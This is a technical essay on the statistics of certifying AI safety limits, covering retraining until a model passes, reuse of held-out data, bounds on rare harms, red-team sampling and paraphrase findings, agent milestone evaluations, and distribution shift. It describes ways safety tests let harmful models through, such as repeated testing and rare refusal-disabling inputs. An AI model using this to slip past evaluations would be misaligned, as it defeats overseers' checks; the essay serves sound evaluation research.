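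An absolute limit gives no such assurance about the existing system. Suppose the chatbot now in use gives dangerous advice in 3% of conversations, and a candidate does so in 1.2%. A test against a 1% limit would pass the candidate about 0.2% of the time. A refusal is correct, because the candidate exceeds the limit, but it keeps in use a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 18,000 more conversations per million than the candidate would.

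The HC-RLHF experiments on language models raise the same doubt if the base model a practitioner goes back to is the one from before the safety training. Chittepu and colleagues report that, on 100 new prompts, the judge rated HC-RLHF's responses more harmless than that model's on 85 and less harmless on 7.

A developer could avoid the problem by requiring only that the candidate be no worse than the current model. With 4,000 prompts for each chatbot, the candidate at 1.2% would easily pass. But the current model always meets this requirement, however harmful it is. Permitted losses can also add up. If each update may be 1 percentage point worse than the last, the model could be 12 points worse after twelve certified updates. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference model, or setting a total tolerance for the whole series.

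Refusal also does nothing about a model already in use inside the laboratory. If engineers have used the candidate to write code for a month before the safety test, "No Solution Found" blocks the public release but leaves that code in place, and the engineers may keep using the model. To make refusal safe in this case, the laboratory would have to run the test before internal use begins, with a constraint that covers internal tasks.

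Some systems have a better fallback than the old model. The method in *Conformal Policy Control*, for example, restricts an unsafe model's outputs instead of rejecting the model. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies AI systems that analyse data and draw conclusions from it. If there is no valid version to start from, the starting version passes every case to a human. Having a human take every case is practical for a few drug studies, but hardly for a chatbot with millions of users.

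### Retraining until a candidate passes

After a refusal, most developers will retrain and test again. Suppose every new candidate is just over the limit and is tested on fresh data at δ = 5%. Each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing its candidate, but a developer who retrains until something passes has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting a pass within twenty attempts. Sun and colleagues note that with a fixed confidence level and no cap on the number of updates, this probability approaches 100%. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 100 harmful candidates, releasing any that passed an uncorrected test led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials.

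Repeated testing is mainly a danger when retraining keeps producing models that exceed the limit only slightly. Twenty candidates at 1.1% would produce at least one pass about one time in five, compared with less than one time in 5,000 for twenty candidates at 1.5%.

Adding data to a failed test has a similar effect. A developer could certify the 1% limit with 299 clean conversations, or with 473 conversations of which at most one is harmful. If the developer chooses one of these tests beforehand, a model that gives harmful answers exactly 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing. But if the developer starts with 299 conversations and extends the sample to 473 whenever it finds one harmful answer, that chance rises to 7.6%.

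### Corrections and their costs

The simplest correction is to divide δ among the attempts. With twenty attempts and a total of 5%, each test gets 0.25%. A 1% limit then requires 597 clean conversations instead of 299. In the test with 4,000 prompts, a model can give at most 23 harmful answers and still pass, down from 29, and the chance of refusing a model whose true rate of harmful answers is 0.5% rises from 2% to 21%. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, this correction cut harmful releases from 97.5% to 3.0%.

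If all the candidates exist before the test, the developer doesn't need to divide δ among them. Zhang and colleagues show that a developer can fix an order in advance, test each candidate at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. But one bad candidate near the front ends the test before the later ones are tried.

A developer who doesn't know how many attempts it will need can give each one a smaller share than the last. Sun and colleagues use a schedule of this kind:

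δ for attempt r = 6δ / (π²r²)

The shares add up to δ however long the series runs. If δ is 5%, the first attempt needs 348 clean conversations, the tenth 806 and the hundredth 1,265. The number grows slowly, but every attempt needs fresh data, so a hundred attempts would use about 107,000 conversations.

Sun and colleagues tried this on two data-analysis systems, one that judged whether two drug products were equivalent and one that judged new product features. In each of 20 runs, a language model proposed ten successive changes to the system. The target was a false-positive rate of at most 5%. When every change went live unchecked, the rate reached 9.8% for the drug system and 18.3% for the product-feature system. When changes were tested on fresh data with shrinking shares of δ, the rate never exceeded 4.5%, and the systems achieved 82% and 96% of the statistical power of an ideal selection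 of valid changes. However, Sun and colleagues could generate fresh test data by simulation, whereas a chatbot developer needs new prompts and someone to grade the answers.

With a sequential test, a developer can look at the results before the sample is complete, provided it plans the looks in advance and meets a stricter requirement. For example, splitting a permitted error of 5% equally between two looks raises the number of clean conversations required at the first from 299 to 368. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists two recent methods of this kind. PACE limits false acceptance when testing adapts to earlier results, and SGM divides the permitted error among updates.

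### Reusing the same held-out data

Fresh data are expensive, so developers want to reuse one held-out set. Dwork and colleagues showed the danger of this with their coin-toss simulation, and they also proposed two safer ways to reuse the set.

The first, Thresholdout, reveals as little as possible about the held-out data. When the analyst asks for a quantity, the algorithm computes it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two values roughly agree, the analyst receives the training value and learns only that the held-out value is close to it. Otherwise, the analyst receives the held-out value plus random noise. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the algorithm stops answering.

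In the coin-toss simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting with 10,000 held-out examples, but its answers could be wrong by up to 4 percentage points, which is too inaccurate for a 1% limit. The proven guarantee requires far more data. For twenty queries, a budget of one, an accuracy of 1 percentage point and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof gives about 113 million examples. Using a fresh sample for each query would take about 670,000 examples in total, by Hoeffding's inequality. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, so far fewer examples may be enough in practice, but a developer who relies on a smaller number no longer has the proven guarantee.

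Their second method, SparseValidate, gives only yes-or-no answers, and the reasoning behind it fits a safety test well. If a developer learns from each refusal only that the candidate failed, and stops at the first pass, then what it trains after a given number of refusals does not depend on any detail of the held-out data. The candidates are therefore equivalent to a list drawn up in advance, and dividing δ by the number of attempts is enough, even with a single held-out set.

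The advantage disappears when the developer learns more. If each refusal also reveals which of ten categories of harm caused the failure, there are 1,023 possible patterns, and the second candidate could be any of 1,023 models. The third could be any of more than a million. A simple correction has to cover them all. For three attempts at the 1% limit, with a total error of 5%, the requirements are:

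| Held-out data | What the developer learns from a refusal | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| One set, reused | Only that the candidate failed | 408 |
| One set, reused | Which of ten categories failed | 1,678 |
| A new set for each attempt | Everything, including the failed answers | 1,224 |

Developers usually want to read the failed answers so they can fix the model. For them, new data are cheaper as well as simpler.

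SNPL, the method of Cho and colleagues, uses the same data to choose among candidates and to test them. It adds random noise to the choice, so that changing any one observation barely affects which candidates it selects. Because the selection then depends little on the quirks of the sample, a modest correction makes the test valid. In their experiments, this correction lowers the permitted error from 10% to about 8%, which the method divides among at most ten shortlisted candidates. The usual correction would divide the 10% among all 2,949 candidates in their text-message study.

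In that study, a new rule had to maintain customer retention without raising costs by more than 50%. With 12,000 observations, SNPL found an acceptable new rule in 99.3% of trials, while the best alternative did so in 34%. None of the rules SNPL returned violated these requirements. But on synthetic data with clearer differences between 2,500 candidates, SNPL returned a new rule in only 20% of trials, compared with 54% for the usual correction.

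SNPL also needs a finite list of candidates that exists before the test. Cho and colleagues built theirs with most of a dataset of 1.2 million observations and kept about 13,000 for SNPL. The method uses the same data to choose among the candidates and to test them, but keeps those data separate from the data used to create the candidates. SNPL does not cover a model that a developer retrains in response to a refusal, because that model was not on the list.

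### Many checkpoints and one evaluation suite

A laboratory saves many checkpoints, or intermediate versions of a model, during training. According to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), developers regularly choose among these checkpoints and decide whether a new version should replace the old one. They use evaluation results for both decisions, and running the same suite each time is convenient. *ReSI* (2026), a paper on safety training, acknowledges that some of its validation examples also appear in its final evaluation and that these results are therefore not independent held-out evidence.

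If a laboratory tests fifty checkpoints on one suite and releases the one with the best score, the stated δ no longer applies. The true error rate is hard to determine because neighbouring checkpoints behave alike and tend to pass or fail together, so fifty of them probably offer fewer chances of a lucky pass than fifty independent models would. Sun and colleagues' experiments show how much can depend on the suite. For the drug system, checking every change against one fixed set of simulated studies let through versions above the 5% target in 20% of runs. The same method let through none for the product system, where the fixed set happened to include the situations in which changes would have exceeded the target.

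The laboratory can still run its suite as often as it likes to choose a checkpoint, then test that checkpoint on a sealed sample that played no part in the choice. Only the final test needs a certificate, so the confidence level is the same whether the laboratory compared two checkpoints or a thousand. If the chosen checkpoint fails, the laboratory needs a new sealed sample, unless it planned for repeated attempts beforehand.

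Successive releases also need a shared cap on the chance of a false certificate. If a laboratory released a model every month, each just over the limit and each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one false certificate in a year would be 46%. Keeping the yearly chance to 5% would require 546 clean conversations per release instead of 299. Outsiders can check whether the laboratory stays within the cap only if it discloses every test on sealed data, including those that ended in refusal.

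## How rare a harm held-out data can rule out

A valid test on sealed data can still certify a limit on the rate of harm that is too high to be useful. The lowest limit it can certify depends mainly on the number of independent trials. A few hundred trials are enough if the developer can tolerate the harm in one conversation out of a hundred, but some harms would be unacceptable even at one in a million.

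### The bound after a clean result

A model with harm rate p gets through n independent trials without a harmful outcome with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a clean result, the upper confidence bound U is the rate at which this probability equals δ:

(1 − U)ⁿ = δ

U = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model refused them all, the bound would be 0.57%, or one in 174.

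The best possible test result is no observed harm, so this limit is also the lowest that any valid method can certify from n independent trials alone. A method that certified a lower limit would have a greater than δ chance of passing a model whose harm rate was just above it. Certifying a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

The released model will produce far more responses than any test includes. Showing that at most one response in 10,000 is harmful takes 29,956 clean trials, and that rate still allows 100,000 harmful responses in every billion. Deployed language models process billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). To certify that a deployment will produce at most one harmful response on average, a developer would need about three times as many clean trials as the deployment has responses.

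Scores close to 100% can mislead for the same reason. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI model that avoided violations in 99.9441% of cases on the company's internal safety benchmarks. If those benchmarks were typical of ordinary use, a violation rate of 0.0559% would mean 559,000 violations in a billion responses.

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem long before language models. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on the large number of trials needed to demonstrate a very small failure probability. For example, to certify that a control system fails at most once in a billion hours, engineers would need to test it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

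### Harm rates that a clean result leaves open

Kaur calculates the chance that models with different harm rates would produce a clean result. The last column below gives the number of trials needed to keep that chance under 5%.

| True harm rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
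| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

With 520 trials, a model that does harm once in 10,000 responses gets a clean result almost as often as a harmless one.

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the harm rate is either p or half of p. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by:

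((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

With 520 prompts and p at 1%, the factor is 0.07, so someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 7%. With p at 0.1%, the factor is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to about 44%.

A developer can therefore work out in advance which harms are too rare for the largest test it can run. With N independent trials, a clean result at least halves the odds only when p is above about 1.39/N. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the feasible maximum, which puts the boundary at about one in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that the field rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. Kaur does not say which harms are that rare, because the rates for the most serious ones, such as help with biological weapons, are largely unmeasured.

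The boundary depends on the question and the budget. If the alternative to p were a rate of zero instead of half of p, the boundary would drop to about one in 144,000. A developer that considered an unsafe release much worse than a delay would want more than a halving of the odds, and that would raise the boundary. Kaur also notes that testers who search for failures can get more evidence from each trial. It is also possible to collect more than 100,000 responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, collected more than three million from each of five small models, although these were repeated answers to only 313 requests.

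When a harm is rare, a single failure in testing is more informative than a clean result. Suppose we test a model on 520 prompts to tell whether its rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000 or half that. One harmful answer nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3%. If the two rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, we would expect about five harmful answers at the higher rate, so seeing only one favors the lower rate by a factor of almost seven.

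### Published tests and negative findings

Kaur compared these requirements with the sizes of eight evaluation suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 items. Seven are large enough to certify a 1% limit if no harm occurs in testing, but none is large enough to certify a 0.1% limit.

The suites are less adequate for comparing two models. Suppose an old model has a harm rate of 1% and a new one has a rate of 0.5%. A suite's statistical power, or chance of detecting this improvement, is between 15% and 59%. Reaching the usual 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

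These figures depend only on the number of items and on assumed harm rates, and some of the suites don't measure harmful responses. The smallest, XSTest, checks whether models wrongly refuse safe requests. The largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test, so even a perfect score on it would not bound the rate of harmful responses. The audit is best read as showing what tests of this size can support.

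The same arithmetic applies to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat such a claim as a statistical test of whether the model's success rate is below a stated threshold. Applying this test to published data, they found that several widely cited negative findings lacked the statistical power to support the thresholds their policy claims implied. If the threshold is one in 1,000, for instance, zero successes in 100 trials is weak evidence that the success rate is below it, because a model exactly at the threshold would produce that result 90% of the time.

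Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. This saving must be relative to tests that allow some successes, because no valid test can show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1% in fewer than 299 trials, even if none succeeds.

### Prompts that resemble one another

The n in these formulas counts independent trials, so the correction for prompts written from the same template applies here too. With 10,000 prompts from 100 templates and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the design effect, the number that n is divided by, is 10.9, so the prompts count as about 917 independent ones. If none of them produces the harm, the upper limit on its rate is 0.33% instead of 0.03%.

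Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate when a test finds no harm. A more careful calculation uses the beta-binomial distribution, which lets each template have its own harm rate. In this example, the 10,000 prompts are then equivalent to about 2,300 independent ones, and the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.13%. By either calculation, the developer would gain more from writing new templates than from adding prompts to the old ones.

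Outsiders can rarely make the correction. In nine public reports on frontier models, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and no information on how strongly the trials were related.

A language model may refuse the same request many times and then comply, because it normally picks each token at random from a probability distribution. Angell and colleagues tested models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most probable token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

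These percentages are shares of requests, so they do not mean that 74% of the answers were harmful. But they show that a test can miss harm if it checks only the most probable answer while users receive randomly sampled ones. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found that models with comparable scores on a few answers per prompt could have substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. To estimate the failure rate users will encounter, a developer should draw a new prompt for each trial and sample the answer with the same settings as in deployment.

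### Average scores and severe outputs

HC-RLHF certifies an average cost, which only loosely limits how common severe responses can be. Suppose a cost model gives scores of −1 or higher, and a developer certifies that the average is at most zero. If a share q of the responses scored 50 or more, the average would be at least 50q − (1 − q), or 51q − 1. The certificate therefore limits q to 1/51, or about 2%, which is about 200 times as high as a limit of one in 10,000.

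The test may also pass a model whose true average is above the limit. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a harm score of 20,000 and all the others score −1. The true average is about +1, which is above the limit, but a sample of 4,000 responses contains no severe one 67% of the time. Then every score in the sample is −1, the standard deviation is zero, and the Student's t bound is also −1. The model therefore passes at least 67% of the time, whatever δ the developer chose. Hoeffding's inequality would still be valid, but with such a wide range of scores its margin would be 387 points at a δ of 5%, and no model could pass.

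A developer worried about severe responses can set a severity threshold and count the responses above it. This replaces the average with a harm rate, for which the exact bound is valid, but a low limit on that rate again requires a very large sample.

### Tasks that take several steps

An AI agent works in steps and may try again after a failure. Evaluators rarely see an agent complete a long, dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself, so they often divide the task into milestones. They start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone and count how often it reaches that milestone.

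Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a record of this kind from 2024, in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They calculated how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, an agent could make with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task was at most 1%. The record supports that limit for 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

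The calculation has three steps:

1. Each model failed 40 runs in total. If the agent passed every milestone with the same probability p, this record would have probability (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is 2.5% when p is about 8.8%. The record does not exclude an agent that succeeds this often.
2. If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. A given run of four attempts succeeds with probability p⁴, or about one in 16,600. Such a run can begin at 166 points within 169 attempts, so the total probability is at most 166 × p⁴, just under 1%.
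3. If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough. The chance of at least four is about 0.8% in ten attempts and more than 1% in eleven.

An agent that passed each milestone 8.8% of the time and kept its progress would complete the task more than 99.9% of the time if given 169 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raised the figure of 169 to 185 with a computer-assisted proof. The figure of 10 is exact, so no similar refinement is available. An agent that saves its files as it works keeps at least some of its progress, so the lower figure is probably more relevant for many real tasks.

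Both figures assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than it was from the prepared state. The evaluation does not test this assumption, which fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, if it finds a route around a milestone, or if the same hidden factor affects several attempts. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that conditions let the agent pass every milestone, and that otherwise it passes none. Separate tests of two milestones would show a 10% success rate at each. Multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance of passing both, but the true chance is 10%.

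### Sampling where failures are likely

Since 3/n is the lowest limit that n independent trials can support, a developer needs a further assumption to go lower. One option is to assume that failures are concentrated in a few places and test there more often. To correct for the uneven sampling, the developer gives each failure a weight:

weight = probability of the input in normal use / probability of the input in the test

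In importance sampling, if the test draws an input 100 times as often as users send it, a failure on that input counts as one hundredth of a failure.

Kim, Gu and colleagues varied the names and numbers in nine templates for school mathematics problems, producing about 100,000 versions of each. The algorithm they used tests some versions, finds which values appear in the failures, and draws those values more often in the next round. The errors were highly concentrated. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7.

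The number of model runs needed for the same precision fell by a factor of between 1 (no saving) and 156. The factor of 156 is an outlier, since the next-best combination of model and template reached 17. It also depended on a majority vote among 16 answers. With a vote among four, there was almost no saving on the same problem.

The algorithm learns only from failures, which is a more serious limitation for safety testing. If the first rounds contain none, it keeps sampling uniformly. Where a million trials produced no failures, Kim, Gu and colleagues reported the exact binomial bound. Their method can measure the rate of a known kind of failure more precisely, but it does not lower the upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures.

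Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers instead of the prompts. They make an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activations, sample that version's answers to a request, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those harmful answers. The original's probability of answering harmfully is then about one in 20,000, and a few dozen samples could be enough to estimate it.

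In experiments, the method's estimates generally agreed with ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs a reliable grader and access to the model's weights, which a developer has. It also relies on the unsafe version doing harm in the same ways as the original. If the original has a harmful behaviour that the unsafe version rarely shows, the estimate will usually be too low.

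Even an accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the requests without trying to defeat the safety training. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had a less than one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the most harmful of 25 paraphrases raised that chance to 19%.

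A third method approaches a rare event in stages. Suppose 10% of responses are longer than 1,000 tokens, 10% of those are longer than 2,000, and two more 10% stages reach the length that worries the developer. The overall probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, but the developer only has to measure probabilities of 10%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study excessively long and repetitive responses. The method needed as few as 200 trials and no access to the model's weights, so the researchers could also test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessive length.

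The approach depends on a scale that leads gradually from ordinary behaviour to the severe event. Length is such a scale, but if a model either refuses to describe a weapon or describes it fully, there may be no useful stages in between. The prompts were also artificial. A formula selected their tokens from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues say the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

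More realistic prompts do not solve the problem of rarity. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a new model writes the next response in real past conversations. Eshra and colleagues note that this method also loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2026), Davidov, Feldman and colleagues estimate how many responses a model gives before the first unsafe one. They acknowledge that even the largest feasible sample may contain no unsafe response.

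### Proving that harm is possible

The tree search in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* can find harmful replies that sampling misses. In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was asked for bomb ingredients, and a reply counted as harmful if it contained one of three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling produced no harmful replies and gave an upper bound of about 5% on their probability. With the same budget, the search proved that the probability was at least six in ten million.

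The lower bound holds with certainty, but the upper bound is about 80,000 times as large, and the true probability could be anywhere between them. To get an upper bound from the same search, a developer would have to treat every unexplored reply as harmful, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) also computes bounds by systematically exploring possible outputs, one prompt at a time.

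Searches for the worst behaviour have the same limitation. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, and established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence assurances about worst-case risk.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast what will happen in a much larger deployment. Their method relies on the fact that a query can have a measurable chance of producing harm even if its first answer was harmless.

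1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model's answer is harmful.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the number of queries in which one would expect to find a score that high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries in the deployment.

With 1,000 test queries, the highest score corresponds to the riskiest query in 1,000. Extending the line predicts the score of the riskiest query in 100,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions, but not all.

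Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard distribution to all the queries, gave a forecast that was too low 72% of the time.

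These forecasts are useful because they can warn of a risk that has not yet appeared in any test answer. But they are not upper confidence bounds. A 95% bound may fall below the true risk at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made.

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the line fitted to the ten highest test scores continues beyond them. A failure with a separate cause, such as a rare phrase that disables the model's refusals, might affect one query in ten million and not show up in those scores if the test is small. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but a billion user queries is a million times more than 1,000 test queries.

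## When deployment differs from the test data

A certificate of at most 1% harm applies only to the population of requests from which the developer drew the test. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice whenever a request mentions one newly approved drug, and never otherwise. In the test pool, one request in 10,000 mentions the drug, so the harm rate is 0.01%. The chatbot then has a 97% chance of giving no harmful answers in 299 test conversations, and the resulting certificate is correct because the harm rate is below 1%. A month after release, a news story raises the drug's share of requests to 5%, which raises the harm rate to 5%.

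A larger test would not have changed the result. With a million conversations, the developer would have measured the 0.01% failure rate almost exactly, and the chatbot would have passed by a wider margin. Someone who read the hundred or so failures might have noticed the drug, but the bound depends only on the number of failures.

*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) shows formally that, whatever the training algorithm, a Seldonian guarantee for the constraint function g does not imply one for g′, the constraint function measured in deployment. To extend the guarantee to g′, a developer needs a linking assumption, which is a claim about how the deployment distribution can differ from the original one.

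In *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) classify shifts, the differences between test data and deployment, by what changes. In a demographic shift, the proportions of different groups change. In a covariate shift, people send different inputs, but the right answer to each input stays the same. In a label shift, outcomes become more or less common, as when a disease is more prevalent in one region than another. In a concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes. For the chatbot, this could happen when a regulator withdraws a drug and advice that used to be sound becomes dangerous. Barrainkua and colleagues add that most real shifts combine several of these.

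### Worst-case limits and their price

The simplest linking assumptions limit the size of the shift without describing it. Let h(x) be the probability that the model does harm on input x, p(x) the share of that input in the test distribution, and q(x) its share in deployment. If no input is more than M times as common in deployment as in the test, then:

deployment harm rate = Σ q(x)h(x) ≤ M × Σ p(x)h(x) = M × test harm rate

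If M is 50, a certified limit of 0.1% becomes a limit of 5% in deployment. In the drug example, M would have to be at least 500.

A developer can instead assume a limit on the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. Since h(x) lies between 0 and 1, moving a share d of the traffic can add at most d to the harm rate:

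deployment harm rate ≤ test harm rate + d

The table shows how each assumption affects a certified limit of 0.1%, and how many clean test conversations a developer would need to certify a limit of 1% in deployment with 95% confidence.

| Linking assumption | A 0.1% limit becomes | Clean conversations needed for 1% in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 0.1% | 299 |
| No input more than 5 times as common | 0.5% | 1,497 |
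| No input more than 50 times as common | 5% | 14,978 |
| Total variation distance at most 0.5% | 0.6% | 598 |
| Total variation distance at most 5% | 5.1% | impossible |

A developer can compensate for a large M by collecting more data, but not for a d above the limit, so the assumption about d is nearly useless for rare harms. To certify a limit of one harmful conversation in 10,000, the developer would have to know that less than 0.01% of the traffic will shift.

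Neither M nor d is easy to establish. M has to hold for every kind of input, including kinds that nobody has thought to count. For example, the share of medical questions could stay constant for years while questions about one drug became 500 times as common. If users can send something that was absent from the test, such as a new file type, M is infinite. To estimate d, a developer could train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones. If the classifier succeeds, d must be at least a certain size, but d could still be large if it fails, because a better classifier might succeed.

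Both formulas also hold h(x) fixed. Users can send different requests, but each request must be as likely to lead to harm as it was in the test, so the formulas don't cover concept shift.

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives worst-case limits on differences in how a model treats social groups. The limits assume that an adversary picks the deployment distribution from all those within a distance B of the original. If unfairness can grow by at most L for each unit of distance, then unfairness in deployment is at most its original value plus L × B. The developer does not have to predict how the population will change, but still has to choose B.

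Releasing a model can itself cause deployment data to differ from the test data. Chen and colleagues give the example of loan applicants who change what they report, or stop applying, in response to the model used to assess them. A new chatbot likewise attracts requests for whatever it does better than the last one, and older logs contain the fewest examples of those requests. This shift is even harder to handle when people deliberately search for failures.

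### Reweighting groups whose proportions change

If a developer knows which groups will become more common, it can estimate the harm rate more precisely than a worst-case limit does. Suppose 90% of test conversations are in English and 10% in other languages, with harm rates of 0.2% and 3%. The average is 0.48%, within a limit of 1%. If other languages make up 40% of conversations after release, the average rises to 1.32%.

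The developer can calculate this before release by applying importance-sampling weights to whole groups instead of single inputs. A harmful answer in English counts as two-thirds of a failure (60% divided by 90%), and one in another language counts as four. The weighted average is 1.32%, the correct figure, and an upper bound on it is valid for deployment. However, uneven weights make the estimate less precise. In this example, 4,000 conversations give about the same precision as 2,000 drawn from the deployment distribution.

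Shifty, a method by Giguere and colleagues, builds this calculation into a Seldonian algorithm. The user names one attribute whose proportions may change, such as sex, and gives either the new proportions or a range for each. The safety test then uses a weighted upper bound on g′. If the user gives ranges, the algorithm searches within them for the proportions that make the bound largest, and the candidate must pass the test at those proportions. In the language example, a range of 20% to 50% for other languages would give a worst case of 1.6%.

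In the main experiments, Giguere and colleagues trained classifiers on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They set δ to 5%, required similar treatment by race, and changed the proportions of men and women after training. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms met the constraint on the original population but often violated it after the shift. When the proportions were known, Shifty's failure rate stayed below 5% and its accuracy was close to that of the ordinary algorithms, but it needed slightly more data to return a classifier. When only ranges were known, it frequently returned no classifier under some constraints.

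Each setting had only 25 trials, and even 25 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 11%. The experiments also don't test whether the linking assumption is realistic, because Giguere and colleagues created the shift by resampling one population, which made the assumption true by construction. They warn that the guarantee may fail if anything besides the group proportions changes, or if the true proportions fall outside the stated range. Shifty's main version also uses Student's t bound, so it is quasi-Seldonian.

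In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) reran Shifty as a baseline for their own method, giving it only ranges. On the same census data and on a dataset about criminal defendants, Shifty returned no solution in up to 5 of 10 runs at a given fairness tolerance. On a larger survey of US incomes, it returned no solution in 1 of 60 runs. Whether a developer gets a model therefore depends heavily on the data and on how strict the constraint is.

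Taturyan and colleagues studied a real shift by training models on income survey data from California and testing them in 11 other states with different racial compositions. Their method aims to keep the rate of positive predictions constant when group proportions change, but the rate still varied somewhat from state to state. They attribute this to differences between the states other than group proportions.

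For a chatbot, the difficulty is choosing which attribute to weight by. Weighting by language would not have corrected for the drug story, because the story changes what people ask within every language. A developer that doesn't trust its forecast of the proportions can instead certify the 1% limit separately for each group, which covers every mixture of them. It doesn't have to divide δ among the groups, because a model that exceeds the limit in some group would have to pass that group's test to be certified, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Ten groups would need 2,990 clean conversations in total. The guarantee still assumes that behaviour within each group stays the same.

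### Replaying old conversations through a new model

How large the shift is in practice is an empirical question, and OpenAI has published the most direct measurement for a frontier chatbot. Its method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps, which *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes:

1. Draw a uniform sample of user messages from recent conversations with the previous model, and keep each conversation only up to that message.
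2. Have the candidate model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grader, in this case another OpenAI model, label each response for every known misbehaviour. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast for deployment.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

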